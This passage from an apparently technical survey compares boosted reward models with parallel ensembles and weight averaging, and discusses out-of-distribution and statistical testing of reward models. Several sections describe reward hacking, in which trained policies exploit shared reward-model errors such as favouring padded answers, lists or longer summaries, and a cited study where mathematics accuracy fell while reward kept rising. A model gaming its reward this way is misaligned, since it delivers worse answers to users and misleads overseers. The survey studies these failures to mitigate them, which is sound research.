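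The theorem also gives little practical assurance for datasets of ordinary size. Its bound on the loss in true reward contains the factor (1 + eᴿ)², where rewards lie between −R and R. With 100,000 preference pairs, R = 5, a coverage coefficient of 1 and a class of reward models so simple that the logarithm in the bound is 1, the bound is about 86, although two rewards can differ by at most 10.

The labels must also be correct. Xu and colleagues assume that annotators choose between responses with the Bradley-Terry probabilities of the true reward, which allows for random disagreement but not for a shared bias. If annotators prefer padded answers, a search that finds the policy's padded answers will collect thousands of pairs in which annotators chose the padded one, and both retraining and boosting on those pairs would strengthen the bias.

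## Combining the components, compared with averaging independent models

Policy training and best-of-N use a boosted reward model's total score exactly as they would an ordinary reward model's score. None of the components added to the starting scorer F₀ is a usable reward model by itself, because each has learned only a correction.

In a parallel ensemble, every member is a complete reward model. Developers train k of them independently on the same preference pairs, often changing only the random seed, and then combine their estimates of the same quantity.

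### Rules for combining independent models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules for turning the members' scores R₁, …, R_k into one reward:

- mean: R̄ = (1/k) Σ R_i
- minimum: min_i R_i
- mean minus a variance penalty: R̄ − λ · (1/k) Σ (R_i − R̄)².

With the mean, a single member that badly overrates a response can raise its reward. The minimum prevents this if at least one member scores the response sensibly, but a single member that underrates a good response can then give it a low reward. The variance penalty lowers the reward of responses on which the members disagree, by an amount that depends on λ.

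The minimum and the variance penalty can give misleading results with models trained on preference pairs. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on score differences within a prompt, so each member may add its own constant to all its scores for that prompt. Suppose one member scores two answers 1 and 2, and another scores them 11 and 10. The minimum always comes from the first member, so the second has no influence. The mean is 6 for both answers, but the variance is 25 for the first and 16 for the second, so a variance penalty favours the second answer only because of these constants.

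Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with this by adding to the training loss a small penalty on the squared sum of each pair's two scores, which pulls those scores towards being centred on zero. Neither the mean nor a boosted sum needs this fix. In the mean, the members' constants average to another constant, which cancels when responses to the same prompt are compared.

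### Shared and chance error

Suppose three independently trained reward models all overrate padded answers by 0.8. Each also makes random errors of up to 0.3, which happen to cancel across the three models.

| Answer | True quality | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 1.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Padded | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

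Averaging removes the chance errors but leaves the shared one, so the padded answer's mean score is 0.3 higher. Its minimum score is 0.2 higher. The variance among the models is 0.047 for both answers, so the variance penalty leaves the difference in mean score at 0.3 for any λ. Only model 1 happens to rank the answers correctly.

Boosting can correct the shared error. If F₀ is the mean, the concise answer's margin over the padded one starts at −0.3. If the data contain many such pairs and annotators choose the concise answer in 62% of them, the rate implied by a true difference of 0.5, then the Bradley-Terry loss on these pairs is lowest at a margin of 0.5. A component that outputs −1 for padded answers and 0 for all others would raise the margin to 0.5 with a total coefficient of 0.8.

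Adding a component can correct an error only if the error shows up in the data and the component can represent it. If annotators chose the padded answer 57% of the time, a margin of −0.3 would already fit their choices, and no component could lower the loss.

If the pairs show the error and a model can represent padding, ordinary training should already have corrected the error. Boosting therefore helps most when the new component can represent something F₀ cannot, when developers have found new pairs since training F₀, or when F₀ has not fitted rare patterns in its data.

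Boosting also does not replace averaging. If F₀ is model 2 alone, that model's chance errors on new prompts would mostly remain, and each added component would introduce some of its own. A developer can reduce both sets of errors by training several boosted models with different seeds and averaging their totals.

For squared error, an exact identity shows what averaging gains:

squared error of the mean = average squared error of the members − variance among the members.

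For the padded answer, this gives 0.64 = 0.687 − 0.047. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (Wood, Mu and colleagues, 2023) derives related decompositions for a wide range of losses and concludes that developers should balance diversity against bias and variance instead of maximising it.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, apply this kind of analysis to reward models under optimisation. If each member's error has variance s² and the errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

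variance of the mean's error = s² · (1/k + ρ(k − 1)/k).

With ρ = 0.5, five members reduce the variance to 60% of a single model's, and adding more members cannot bring it below 50%. The expected disagreement, measured as the variance among the members, is s²(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k when they have no separate offsets. With five members and ρ = 0.9, it is only 0.08s², while the mean's error still has a variance of 0.92s². Close agreement can therefore mean that the models are all right or all wrong in the same way.

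Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases. If padded answers were 0.8 better than the table lists, the three models would produce the same scores with no shared error. Only outside evidence, such as a gold model, can distinguish them. But random noise in a gold model's scores shifts every member's measured error by the same amount, so it looks exactly like shared error. Two gold measures with independent errors would avoid this problem.

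Their analysis also shows that, for best-of-N under their assumptions about the errors, the expected loss in quality relative to the best of the N candidates is at most 2√(2v log N), where v bounds the spread of the mean's error. With ρ = 0.5, averaging five members reduces v by 40%, which lowers this limit by 23%. Raising N from 64 to 1,024 then cancels that reduction.

Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) give a more optimistic result in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*. Under assumptions they call mild, the gap between the results of training on the average of n reward models and training on the gold reward shrinks at a rate of 1/√n. This can't apply to the padding example, where the models share the same error and the mean's error stays at 0.8 however many are averaged.

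### Disagreement between boosted components

Disagreement in a parallel ensemble is informative because all the members estimate the same quantity, which isn't true of boosted components. In the padding example, F₀ gives the padded answer 1.3 and the correction contributes −0.8. Their sum, 0.5, is exactly right. The gap between them reflects the size of the correction, not the uncertainty of the total. Boosting's reweighting also pushes later components to differ from earlier ones.

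For the same reason, the minimum of boosted components has no clear meaning. Suppose F₀ scores two answers 5 and 1, and neither needs correcting, so h₁ is 0 for both. The minimum of F₀ and h₁ is then 0 for both answers, so it no longer distinguishes them.

Partial sums, such as the totals after 500 and 550 rounds, are better candidates for ensemble members than individual components because each is a complete scorer. But *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles* (2020) notes that partial sums from one training run are highly correlated. It proposes a "virtual ensemble" that keeps only every K-th partial sum from the second half of training. This ensemble behaves like separately trained models when K and the number of rounds are large, and such large values are feasible with trees but not with a handful of adapters.

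The safer way to estimate uncertainty is to train several complete boosted models and compare their totals. *Detecting and Mitigating Test-time Failure Risks via Model-agnostic Uncertainty Learning* (2021) does this with boosted trees, using different seeds and random subsamples of the data. For a reward model, a developer could save compute by training several sets of trees on one frozen F₀. Disagreement among the sets would then reflect uncertainty about the corrections but not about F₀.

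### Experiments with parallel ensembles

Coste and colleagues were the first to study ensembles as a defence against overoptimisation in RLHF for language models. They adapted Gao and colleagues' gold-model design to open models. They used a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then trained five smaller reward models, usually with 44 million parameters each, on all the pairs. The five differed only in the initialisation of the reward head and the order of the data. In one version of the experiment, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between annotators.

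With best-of-N up to N = 12,500, all three combination rules (the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty) improved the final gold reward over the average single model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the mean still led to overoptimisation, but the other two rules did not.

In PPO training without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 eliminated it with either rule. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which substantially lowered the policy's final performance. Adding a fourth ensemble member helped noticeably, but a fifth made little difference.

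With noisy labels, the variance among the members' scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained on their mean, but only 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean gained reward from responses that only some members scored too highly. The experimental design favours ensembles to some extent, because random label flips add errors that models with different seeds may fit differently. Errors that human annotators share would not average out like this.

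Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion using human preference data. They pretrained T5, a language model from Google, five times from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times per task, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were summarising Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and writing summaries consistent with their source. Models of the same size had almost identical accuracy on test pairs similar to their training data. But on the first two tasks, two models with different pretraining seeds gave their highest scores to different responses from the same set of 16 more than half the time.

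Ensembles worked better when their members had different pretraining seeds than when only their fine-tuning seeds differed. For Reddit summaries chosen from 64 candidates, the win rate over the starting policy was 85.3% with a single 3-billion-parameter reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds and 90.0% with an ensemble of five pretraining seeds. The table shows reinforcement learning on the same task with the weakest KL penalty tested. A larger T5 reward model scored the final policies.

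| Size of each reward model | Single model | Mean of five fine-tuning seeds | Mean of five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | −1.78 | −1.31 | −0.82 |
| 770 million | 1.43 | 1.56 | 2.04 |
| 3 billion | 1.73 | 2.36 | 2.37 |

Ensembling helped at every size, but at the smallest size it still did worse than a stronger KL penalty. The combination rule mattered little, though the mean was usually the best or close to it and the minimum was generally worse than the others. The larger T5 model used as a judge was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members, so it may share their errors. Evaluation with PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, showed more reward hacking.

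The ensembles did not prevent reward hacks that all the members rewarded. In the assistant data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained a list, but after training on the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied longer passages from the posts. Training for factual consistency produced shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because less detailed summaries contain fewer mistakes.

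Boosting on the original pairs would probably not have stopped the lists. Since lists were equally common among preferred and rejected answers, a component that penalises them everywhere would have an edge close to zero.

More recent work also finds shared errors. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports biases related to length, overconfidence and sycophancy in five contemporary reward models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), the reward was the average judgement of four language models from different developers, including the model being trained. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose at first, but with longer training it fell while the average reward kept rising. Using models from different developers therefore doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent.

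### Merging several models into one

Parallel ensembles multiply the compute needed for scoring. Sharing a single language model among several reward heads takes less compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three linear heads on a shared model with 1.3 billion parameters reduced overoptimisation compared with a standard reward model.

WARM, the method of Ramé and colleagues, averages the reward models' weights instead of their scores, so only one model has to run during policy training. The models must have the same pretraining, because otherwise their averaged weights don't form a working model. This rules out the pretraining diversity that helped most in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments.

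Ramé and colleagues show that, in a simplified linear setting where each training run learns a feature with probability p, averaging the scores of many models gives that feature an influence proportional to p, while averaging their weights makes it proportional to p². A quirk learned in 20% of runs keeps 20% of its influence when scores are averaged and 4% when weights are averaged. A length bias learned in every run keeps all its influence with either method. When the researchers flipped 25% of the training labels, averaging two models' weights fitted the flipped labels less closely than averaging their scores and was more accurate on unfamiliar test pairs, though by less than a percentage point.

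On Reddit summaries, a policy trained with a WARM model made from six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model, with a larger language model as the judge. Averaging ten models delayed the eventual decline but did not raise the peak. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tested WARM and two other robust reward models on a bias that all three rewarded, and the bias grew during PPO training with each.

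In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) create the diversity inside one model. They copy the feed-forward layers of a fine-tuned language model into eight "experts". One expert processes every token with a fixed weight, usually 0.75, and a router sends each token to two, four or six of the other seven. They train this model on preference pairs, then merge the experts into an ordinary network by taking a weighted average. They use 1,000 pairs to learn the seven routed experts' weights in that average.

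With a 1.1-billion-parameter base model, the gold reward collapsed when the policy trained on an ordinary reward model. When the policy trained on UMM-RM, the gold reward peaked higher and declined much less. The table shows how policies trained with the six-expert version of UMM-RM compared with other policies, as judged by GPT-4.1 nano. Each ensemble had four members.

| Opponent's reward | Wins | Ties | Losses |
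|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 36.4% | 42.3% | 21.3% |
| Ensemble mean | 22.0% | 60.4% | 17.6% |
| Ensemble minimum | 28.3% | 60.2% | 11.5% |
| Ensemble with variance penalty | 23.9% | 62.4% | 13.7% |
| None (the starting policy) | 36.4% | 34.3% | 29.3% |

UMM-RM's lead over the ensemble mean is small, and its four-expert version lost to the ensemble mean, with 11.8% wins and 17.1% losses. The gain over the starting policy is also modest. The ordinary reward model is a weak baseline, since it ranked only 44.6% of pairs correctly on a separate test of helpfulness, which is worse than guessing. UMM-RM has a clearer advantage over the ensemble in speed. It took about two hours to train, compared with four for the ensemble and one for the ordinary model. It scored responses as fast as the ordinary model, while the ensemble took four times as long.

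Developers can't merge boosted adapters by averaging their weights, as WARM does with its reward models. Averaging works in WARM because all the models have learned the same task. Each boosted adapter has learned a different correction, and the reward depends on the sum of their outputs.

### The scale of the reward

Multiplying every reward by a positive number c changes the training objective to

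E[c · r] − τ · KL = c · (E[r] − (τ/c) · KL).

The factor c in front doesn't affect which policy is best, so multiplying the rewards by c has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing the KL coefficient by c.

Additional boosting rounds tend to enlarge the score margins between responses, even on pairs that are already in the right order. Suppose further rounds double every score difference without changing any ranking. A KL coefficient of 0.1 then has the effect that 0.05 had before. If a response's score was 0.5 too high, the error originally multiplied its odds by 148, and after the doubling it multiplies them by about 22,000. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the gap between training on the learned reward and training on the gold reward grows as the KL penalty weakens. The boosted model could therefore lead to more reward hacking even though it ranks responses exactly as before.

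Averaging, by contrast, makes the scores less spread out, because chance errors partly cancel. If a single model's chance errors vary as much as the true reward does, the mean of five such models has a standard deviation 23% smaller than a single model's. Shrinking the scores this much is equivalent to raising the KL coefficient by 29%, so part of an ensemble's advantage at a fixed coefficient may come from a stronger penalty.

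A developer can correct for scale by dividing each reward model's scores by their within-prompt standard deviation, measured on a fixed set of responses from the starting policy. This doesn't help if boosting has stretched some differences far more than others. Best-of-N needs no correction for scale, since multiplying all the scores by the same positive constant leaves their order unchanged.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

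A fair test of boosting against a parallel ensemble would give both methods the same preference pairs, including any that developers found by searching for errors. Otherwise the boosted model might do better only because it has more data. Both should start from the same language model and have equal compute for training and for scoring responses. BoostLLM compared five boosted adapters with five averaged ones, using the same number of parameters for both.

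The KL coefficient needs separate tuning for each method. Ramé and colleagues found that the best coefficient was lower for WARM than for a single reward model, so a shared value would have disadvantaged one of them. Comparing gold reward at equal KL divergence is also informative, provided the gold model was trained on different data from the reward models.

The comparison should also include one larger reward model that takes about as much compute to run as the whole ensemble. Eisenstein and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison of this kind, between five models of 770 million parameters each and one of 3 billion. The ensemble members were pretrained with different seeds, and the reward was the mean of their scores. For reinforcement learning, the table gives the best result across the KL coefficients tested.

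| Task | Five smaller models | One larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, win rate with best-of-64 | 85.0% | 85.3% |
| Assistant answers, win rate with best-of-32 | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| Reddit summaries, reward after reinforcement learning | 2.04 | 1.73 |
| Assistant answers, reward after reinforcement learning | 2.29 | 2.32 |

The ensemble was clearly ahead only in reinforcement learning on summaries, although it had 28% more parameters in total. Likewise, a boosted reward model could beat its own starting scorer but be no better than a larger model trained in the ordinary way.

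## Testing on familiar and unfamiliar preference data

Pairwise accuracy is the share of test pairs that a reward model ranks in the order the labels give. For n pairs,

accuracy = (number of pairs with a positive margin) / n.

Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. Accuracy ignores the size of the margins, so pairs with margins of −0.1 and −5 each count as one error, although their Bradley-Terry losses are 0.74 and 5.01. Further boosting rounds can widen margins without reordering any responses, so a test of boosting should report the loss as well as the accuracy.

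To test on familiar data, researchers split one preference dataset by prompt, train on most of it and measure accuracy on the rest. To test on unfamiliar data, they apply the same reward model, without further training, to pairs from other datasets. Boosting needs both tests because each component learns from errors on the training dataset. A component may correct an error that annotators anywhere would recognise, or it may fit a pattern specific to that dataset, and both improve accuracy on the dataset's held-out pairs.

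### New prompts, new responses and new criteria

"Out-of-distribution" can mean that the prompts are new, that the responses come from language models absent from the training data, or that the annotators apply different criteria. New responses matter most for reward hacking, since training changes the responses a policy writes.

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, measured the effects of new prompts and new responses separately. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset with four responses per prompt from a pool of 17 language models. They trained reward models on two of the four responses to each of 51,200 prompts, then built four test sets:

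- in-domain: the other two responses to the training prompts
- prompt-disjoint: responses from the same 17 language models to new prompts
- response-disjoint: responses from four other language models to the training prompts
- mutual-disjoint: responses from those four language models to the new prompts.

One gold reward model, ArmoRM, labelled every pair. The criteria therefore never change, and the experiment gives no information about new annotators.

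For the three sets with four responses per prompt, Hong and colleagues report Kendall's τ, which is the number of correctly ranked pairs minus the number of wrongly ranked pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. If there are no ties, accuracy equals (1 + τ)/2. The table uses this formula to put all four tests on the same scale.

| Reward model | In-domain | New prompts | New response models | Both new |
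|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, ordinary loss | 81.3% | 80.8% | 75.6% | 75.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, with BSR | 81.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 76.0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary loss | 84.2% | 84.2% | 78.0% | 77.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, with BSR | 84.2% | 84.2% | 78.1% | 77.9% |

New prompts lower accuracy by at most half a point, while new response models lower it by about six points. The usual held-out split changes only the prompts, so it would have missed nearly all of this loss.

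BSR, or batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, is the remedy that Hong and colleagues propose. It adds a penalty to the Bradley-Terry loss:

L = L_BT + λ · (average score of all responses in the batch)².

They argue that Bradley-Terry training makes the sizes of the model's internal states vary more and more, and that this hurts accuracy on unfamiliar data. BSR reduced this variation in their experiments, but the reason is less clear, since its penalty depends only on the batch's average score, so scores of 10 and −10 cancel. The penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used to centre scores is stricter because it applies to each pair separately.

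With new response models, BSR raised accuracy by 0.6 points for the Llama model and 0.1 for the Qwen model, so most of the six-point drop remained. Hong and colleagues report larger gains for larger models in both families. They also tried a loss function with extra terms that push chosen scores above zero and rejected scores below it. With new response models, it lowered accuracy by 0.9 points for Llama and 2.1 for Qwen. This is mild evidence that boosting could also lower accuracy in this setting, since it too tends to widen margins.

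### Moving to another dataset

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) allow all three kinds of shift at once in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*. They study weak-to-strong training, in which a large model learns from labels assigned by a small one. Researchers use this as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves.

The experiments used three datasets on helpfulness and three on harmlessness. For each dataset, Le and colleagues trained a small reward model, the teacher, on the original labels of half the training pairs. The teacher then relabelled the other half, and the researchers trained a large reward model on those labels. They tested every model on held-out pairs from its own dataset and on the other two datasets in the same category, and averaged results over three training runs.

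Besides plain training on the teacher's labels, they tested three methods. A confidence-based method encourages the large model to make confident predictions, so that it copies fewer of the teacher's mistakes. In SEAM, the large model writes reasons for and against the responses, and the small model then chooses the label. Their own method, ANCHOR, penalises the squared distance between the large model's final-layer states and those of a frozen copy from before training, which limits how far the large model's features drift.

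The table shows the results for models trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The teacher is a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, and the large model is a Llama model with 8 billion.

| Reward model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | Drop | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, original labels | 74.03% | 52.96% | 21.07 | 63.89% |
| Large model, original labels | 79.34% | 60.98% | 18.36 | 73.50% |
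| Large model, teacher's labels | 75.74% | 54.42% | 21.32 | 68.69% |
| Confidence-based | 71.91% | 61.02% | 10.89 | 71.53% |
| SEAM | 58.36% | 62.91% | −4.55 | 70.14% |
| ANCHOR | 77.60% | 61.15% | 16.45 | 71.82% |

The teacher does little better than chance on Anthropic Helpful. Annotators chose the longer response in 59% of that dataset's pairs, so always picking the longer response would probably be more accurate than the teacher.

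Accuracy on HelpSteer3, the familiar test, is a poor guide to accuracy on other datasets. Plain training is 3.8 points more accurate than the confidence-based method on HelpSteer3, but the confidence-based method is 6.6 points better on Anthropic Helpful and 2.8 points better on UltraFeedback. SEAM has the highest score on Anthropic Helpful and by far the lowest on HelpSteer3.

The drop overstates what goes wrong in transfer, because Anthropic Helpful is also a harder test. A large model trained on Anthropic Helpful's own labels reaches only 72.64% there. The 18.36-point drop for the large model with original labels therefore has two parts:

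18.36 = (79.34 − 72.64) + (72.64 − 60.98) = 6.70 + 11.66.

Only the 11.66 points come from training on the wrong source. This loss averages 5.22 points across all six datasets and two model families. Using the teacher's labels instead of the original ones adds 0.23 points to the loss with ANCHOR, 1.15 with plain training and 2.83 with SEAM. So the loss with ANCHOR is still about as large as with ordinary training on the original labels. ANCHOR also failed in one case, scoring 2.6 points below its own teacher when a Qwen model moved from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful.

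The datasets differ in too many ways to identify the cause. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens and its chosen responses 389, compared with 162 and 56 for Anthropic Helpful. HelpSteer3 also records graded judgements from several annotators, while Anthropic Helpful records a single choice between two answers. Le and colleagues therefore call the change a compound shift.

ANCHOR's results suggest that a reward model transfers better if training disturbs its original features less. Boosted adapters can disturb those features, unlike boosted trees trained on frozen embeddings. A developer could add ANCHOR's penalty to each adapter's loss, but this is an inference, since ANCHOR doesn't use boosting.

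A component can learn patterns specific to one data source even when its features are frozen. Annotators chose the longer response in 59% of Anthropic Helpful pairs but only 34% of pairs in RAIL, one of the harmlessness datasets. If few responses tie in length, a component that rewards length has an edge of 0.18 on Anthropic Helpful and −0.32 on RAIL. Boosting on Anthropic Helpful could add such a component, which would hurt performance on RAIL.

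### GRM and joint training on attribute scores

Many later experiments use the set-up from GRM, a method from Yang, Ding and colleagues' 2024 paper *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*. GRM keeps a text-generation loss alongside the preference loss, so the language model retains more of what it learned before reward training. The common protocol is to train on 40,000 or 400,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preferences, and test on other data such as RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2.

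Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, follow this protocol to test another way of improving the features. Their model, SMORM, has two linear heads on one language model. One head learns from preference pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. The other predicts separate scores for attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity, and its loss is the squared error:

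L = −log σ(r(x, y_chosen) − r(x, y_rejected)) + ‖R(x, y) − s‖².

Here r is the single score, R is the list of predicted attribute scores, and s is the list of scores that annotators gave. The pairs and the scored responses can come from different datasets. Both losses train the same language model, so the attribute scores affect the features that the preference head uses. After training, a developer can use the preference head alone.

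The table shows RewardBench results for reward models based on Gemma-2B-it, each trained on 40,000 pairs. SMORM also learned from HelpSteer2, a set of about 20,000 responses with attribute scores from human annotators. The GRM row gives the best of four variants.

| Reward model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.7 | 37.5 | 66.2 | 58.4 | 64.2 |
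| Ensemble of three | 96.1 | 38.2 | 58.8 | 67.6 | 65.2 |
| GRM | 94.7 | 40.8 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 69.5 |
| SMORM, preference head | 96.1 | 44.1 | 81.1 | 62.7 | 71.0 |

SMORM had more data than the other methods here, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of joint training. A smaller experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model is more informative, because the attribute scores covered only responses already in the preference data. There, SMORM's preference head averaged 69.6, compared with 65.8 for an ordinary reward model.

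Zhang and colleagues also claim that leading methods struggle out of distribution. Their evidence comes from policy optimisation, not pairwise accuracy. They trained reward models on Skywork80K, a preference dataset, then applied them to prompts from Unified-Feedback. A gold reward model trained on Unified-Feedback scored the results. With Gemma-2B-it, GRM's gold reward rose during PPO but fell in best-of-N as N grew to 405. The gold reward for ODIN, a method that learns separate rewards for quality and length, rose modestly in best-of-N but fell during PPO. SMORM's gold reward rose steadily in both.

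The evidence does not fully support the claim of a special weakness out of distribution. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, neither the ordinary reward model nor GRM showed clear reward hacking on unfamiliar prompts, while on familiar prompts GRM's gold reward rose and then fell during PPO. The familiar and unfamiliar conditions also used different training sets, of 20,000 and about 80,000 pairs, so distribution was not the only difference between them.

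SMORM comes with a theorem that a response's average predicted attribute score is at least c · r − ε, where r is its preference score and c and ε are constants. If c is positive, a higher preference score guarantees a higher minimum for the predicted attribute score. But the theorem's assumptions allow c to be zero, and the predicted attribute scores can be wrong in the same way as the preference score.

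Attribute scores are useful for boosting because they contain information that a preference label leaves out. If annotators have scored both answers in a pair for correctness and verbosity, a developer can see whether a component that raises accuracy is tracking correctness or verbosity.

### How these tests mislead

Public preference datasets share examples, so a test set may contain training pairs. HelpSteer2 and Skywork80K overlap, so Zhang and colleagues could restrict HelpSteer2 to the examples found in both. If a reward model were trained on Skywork80K and tested on HelpSteer2, its score would partly reflect memorization.

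Overlap between training and test data affects some methods more than others. Suppose a tenth of the test pairs also occur in the training data, and two reward models each rank 75% of new pairs correctly. If an ordinary model ranks 90% of the repeated pairs correctly and a boosted one ranks 99%, boosting appears to raise overall accuracy by 0.9 points, even though both models are equally accurate on new pairs. Researchers can easily remove exact duplicates, but they also need to search for reworded prompts and lightly edited responses.

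Annotators for different datasets can also disagree about which answers are better. Suppose one dataset's annotators favour thorough answers and another's favour brief ones, and that this difference reverses the preferred answer in 30% of the second dataset's pairs. A reward model that perfectly reproduces the first group's preferences would score 70% on the second dataset. The lower score would reflect the annotators' disagreement rather than a fault in the model, and boosting on the first dataset would not raise it. To tell whether a low score comes from different criteria or a failure on new inputs, researchers would need annotators from the training source to relabel a sample of the unfamiliar pairs.

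Noisy labels limit the accuracy a model can reach. At the 16% error rate estimated earlier, even a perfect reward model would score only 84%. Hong and colleagues avoid this noise by having one gold model assign every label, so their accuracies aren't comparable with those on human data.

If the test set's annotators share a bias, an improvement to the reward model can look like a decline. For example, if they favour padded answers, a component that corrects the length bias will improve the reward model but lower its measured accuracy.

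An average can hide a group of pairs on which the model fails. All the models in the RewardBench table rank fewer than half of the Chat-Hard pairs correctly, which is worse than guessing, yet their averages lie between 64 and 71. SMORM's average is 1.5 points higher than GRM's, but it scores 15.7 points higher in safety and 14.3 points lower in reasoning. Hong and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model on RM-Bench, another general benchmark. The strongest BSR penalty raised accuracy on the hard pairs from 47.8% to 55.7% and lowered it on the easy pairs from 88.4% to 81.9%, while the overall score moved only from 70.1% to 70.0%.

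In Le and colleagues' experiments, scores fell by an average of 5.22 points on transfer, but the drop was much larger for the helpfulness datasets (about 8.4 points) than for the harmlessness ones (about 2.0). On PKU-SafeRLHF, a harmlessness dataset, the large Llama model scored higher after training on RAIL (96.48%) than after training on PKU-SafeRLHF itself (89.28%). An unfamiliar dataset is not always harder, so an average over several datasets mixes losses with gains like this one.

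### Whether a two-point gain is real

Suppose an ordinary reward model scores 75% on 1,000 test pairs and a boosted one scores 77%. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n independent pairs is

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.75 × 0.25/1000), or about 1.4 points.

If the two models had been tested on different sets of 1,000 pairs, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.9 points. The 95% confidence interval for the gain would be −1.7 to 5.7 points, which is consistent with no improvement.

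Testing both models on the same pairs is more precise, because pairs that both rank correctly or both rank wrongly cancel out. Let b be the number of pairs that only the boosted model ranks correctly, and c the number that only the ordinary model does. The gain is (b − c)/n, with standard error

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

The precision now depends on how often the models disagree:

| Pairs on which the models disagree | b | c | Standard error | 95% interval for the gain |
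|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 30 | 10 | 0.6 points | 0.8 to 3.2 |
| 10% | 60 | 40 | 1.0 points | 0.0 to 4.0 |
| 20% | 110 | 90 | 1.4 points | −0.8 to 4.8 |

A boosted model differs from its starting scorer F₀ only by the added components, so the two may disagree on few pairs, and a two-point gain can then be convincing. A separately trained larger model will probably disagree with the boosted model much more often. If they disagree on 20% of pairs, a researcher needs about 3,900 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true two-point difference at the usual 5% significance level.

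These figures are calculated as if the pairs were independent. Pairs that share a prompt are not, so researchers should resample whole prompts when they estimate the error. Repeating the training with new seeds measures variation between training runs and does not reduce the sampling error of the test set. For instance, HelpSteer3's test set has 915 pairs, so ANCHOR's lead of 1.86 points over plain training amounts to about 17 pairs, however many seeds are averaged.

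### Controls for a test of boosting

None of these experiments tests boosting, but they show what such a test would need. All methods should have the same preference pairs and equal compute, as in the comparison with parallel ensembles. An improvement over F₀ alone is weak evidence that boosting helps, because several other things could cause it. Each comparison in the table rules out one of these other causes.

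| Compare the boosted model with | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| F₀ trained for longer, with the same total training compute | F₀ had not finished learning |
| One larger model with the same compute per response | any extra capacity would have helped |
| A parallel ensemble with the same compute per response | the gain comes from averaging out chance error |
| The same components trained without reference to F₀'s errors, then added | new features helped, whatever they were trained on |

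The right size for the larger comparison model depends on whether boosting adds adapters or trees. A 2-billion-parameter reward model with four boosted adapters needs five passes per response, so it should be compared with five separate 2-billion-parameter models and with a single model of roughly 10 billion parameters. Boosted trees need far less computation, so a small neural network trained on the same embeddings is a better comparison for them than a larger language model.

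Researchers should also report accuracy and loss after every round, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Hong and colleagues define overoptimisation of a reward model as rising accuracy on the training and in-domain pairs while accuracy on the other test sets stalls or falls. Researchers can't detect this from a single score for the finished model. If the curves for familiar and unfamiliar data diverge after round 5, the components added later have probably learned patterns specific to the training source.

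The researcher has to choose the stopping round without looking at the test results. If 20 equally good models had measured accuracies that varied independently with a standard error of 1.4 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 2.6 points better than it is. The bias would be smaller for successive boosting rounds, which share most of their components, but it would still favour boosting over a rival with only one version to test. The same problem affects other methods with several variants. In Zhang and colleagues' 40,000-pair comparison, the four versions of GRM had average RewardBench scores ranging from 61.7 to 69.5, and the weakest did worse than the ordinary reward model.

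Stopping on held-out pairs from the training source avoids this bias but doesn't guarantee that the chosen round will work well on unfamiliar data. Le and colleagues tried it when training on the teacher's labels for HelpSteer3. Compared with training for the full three epochs, early stopping raised the Llama model's accuracy by 2.3 points on Anthropic Helpful and 1.5 on UltraFeedback, but lowered the Qwen model's by 3.1 and 0.8 points, respectively.

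With three sources, a researcher can train the boosted components on one (such as HelpSteer3), choose the stopping round on another (UltraFeedback) and run the final test on the third (Anthropic Helpful). Trying every assignment of these roles gives six tests, and a gain that appears in only one of them may reflect a lucky match between datasets. The researcher should also use the second source to choose settings for the larger model and the ensemble, since otherwise only the boosted model would benefit from it.

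## Testing with changed inputs

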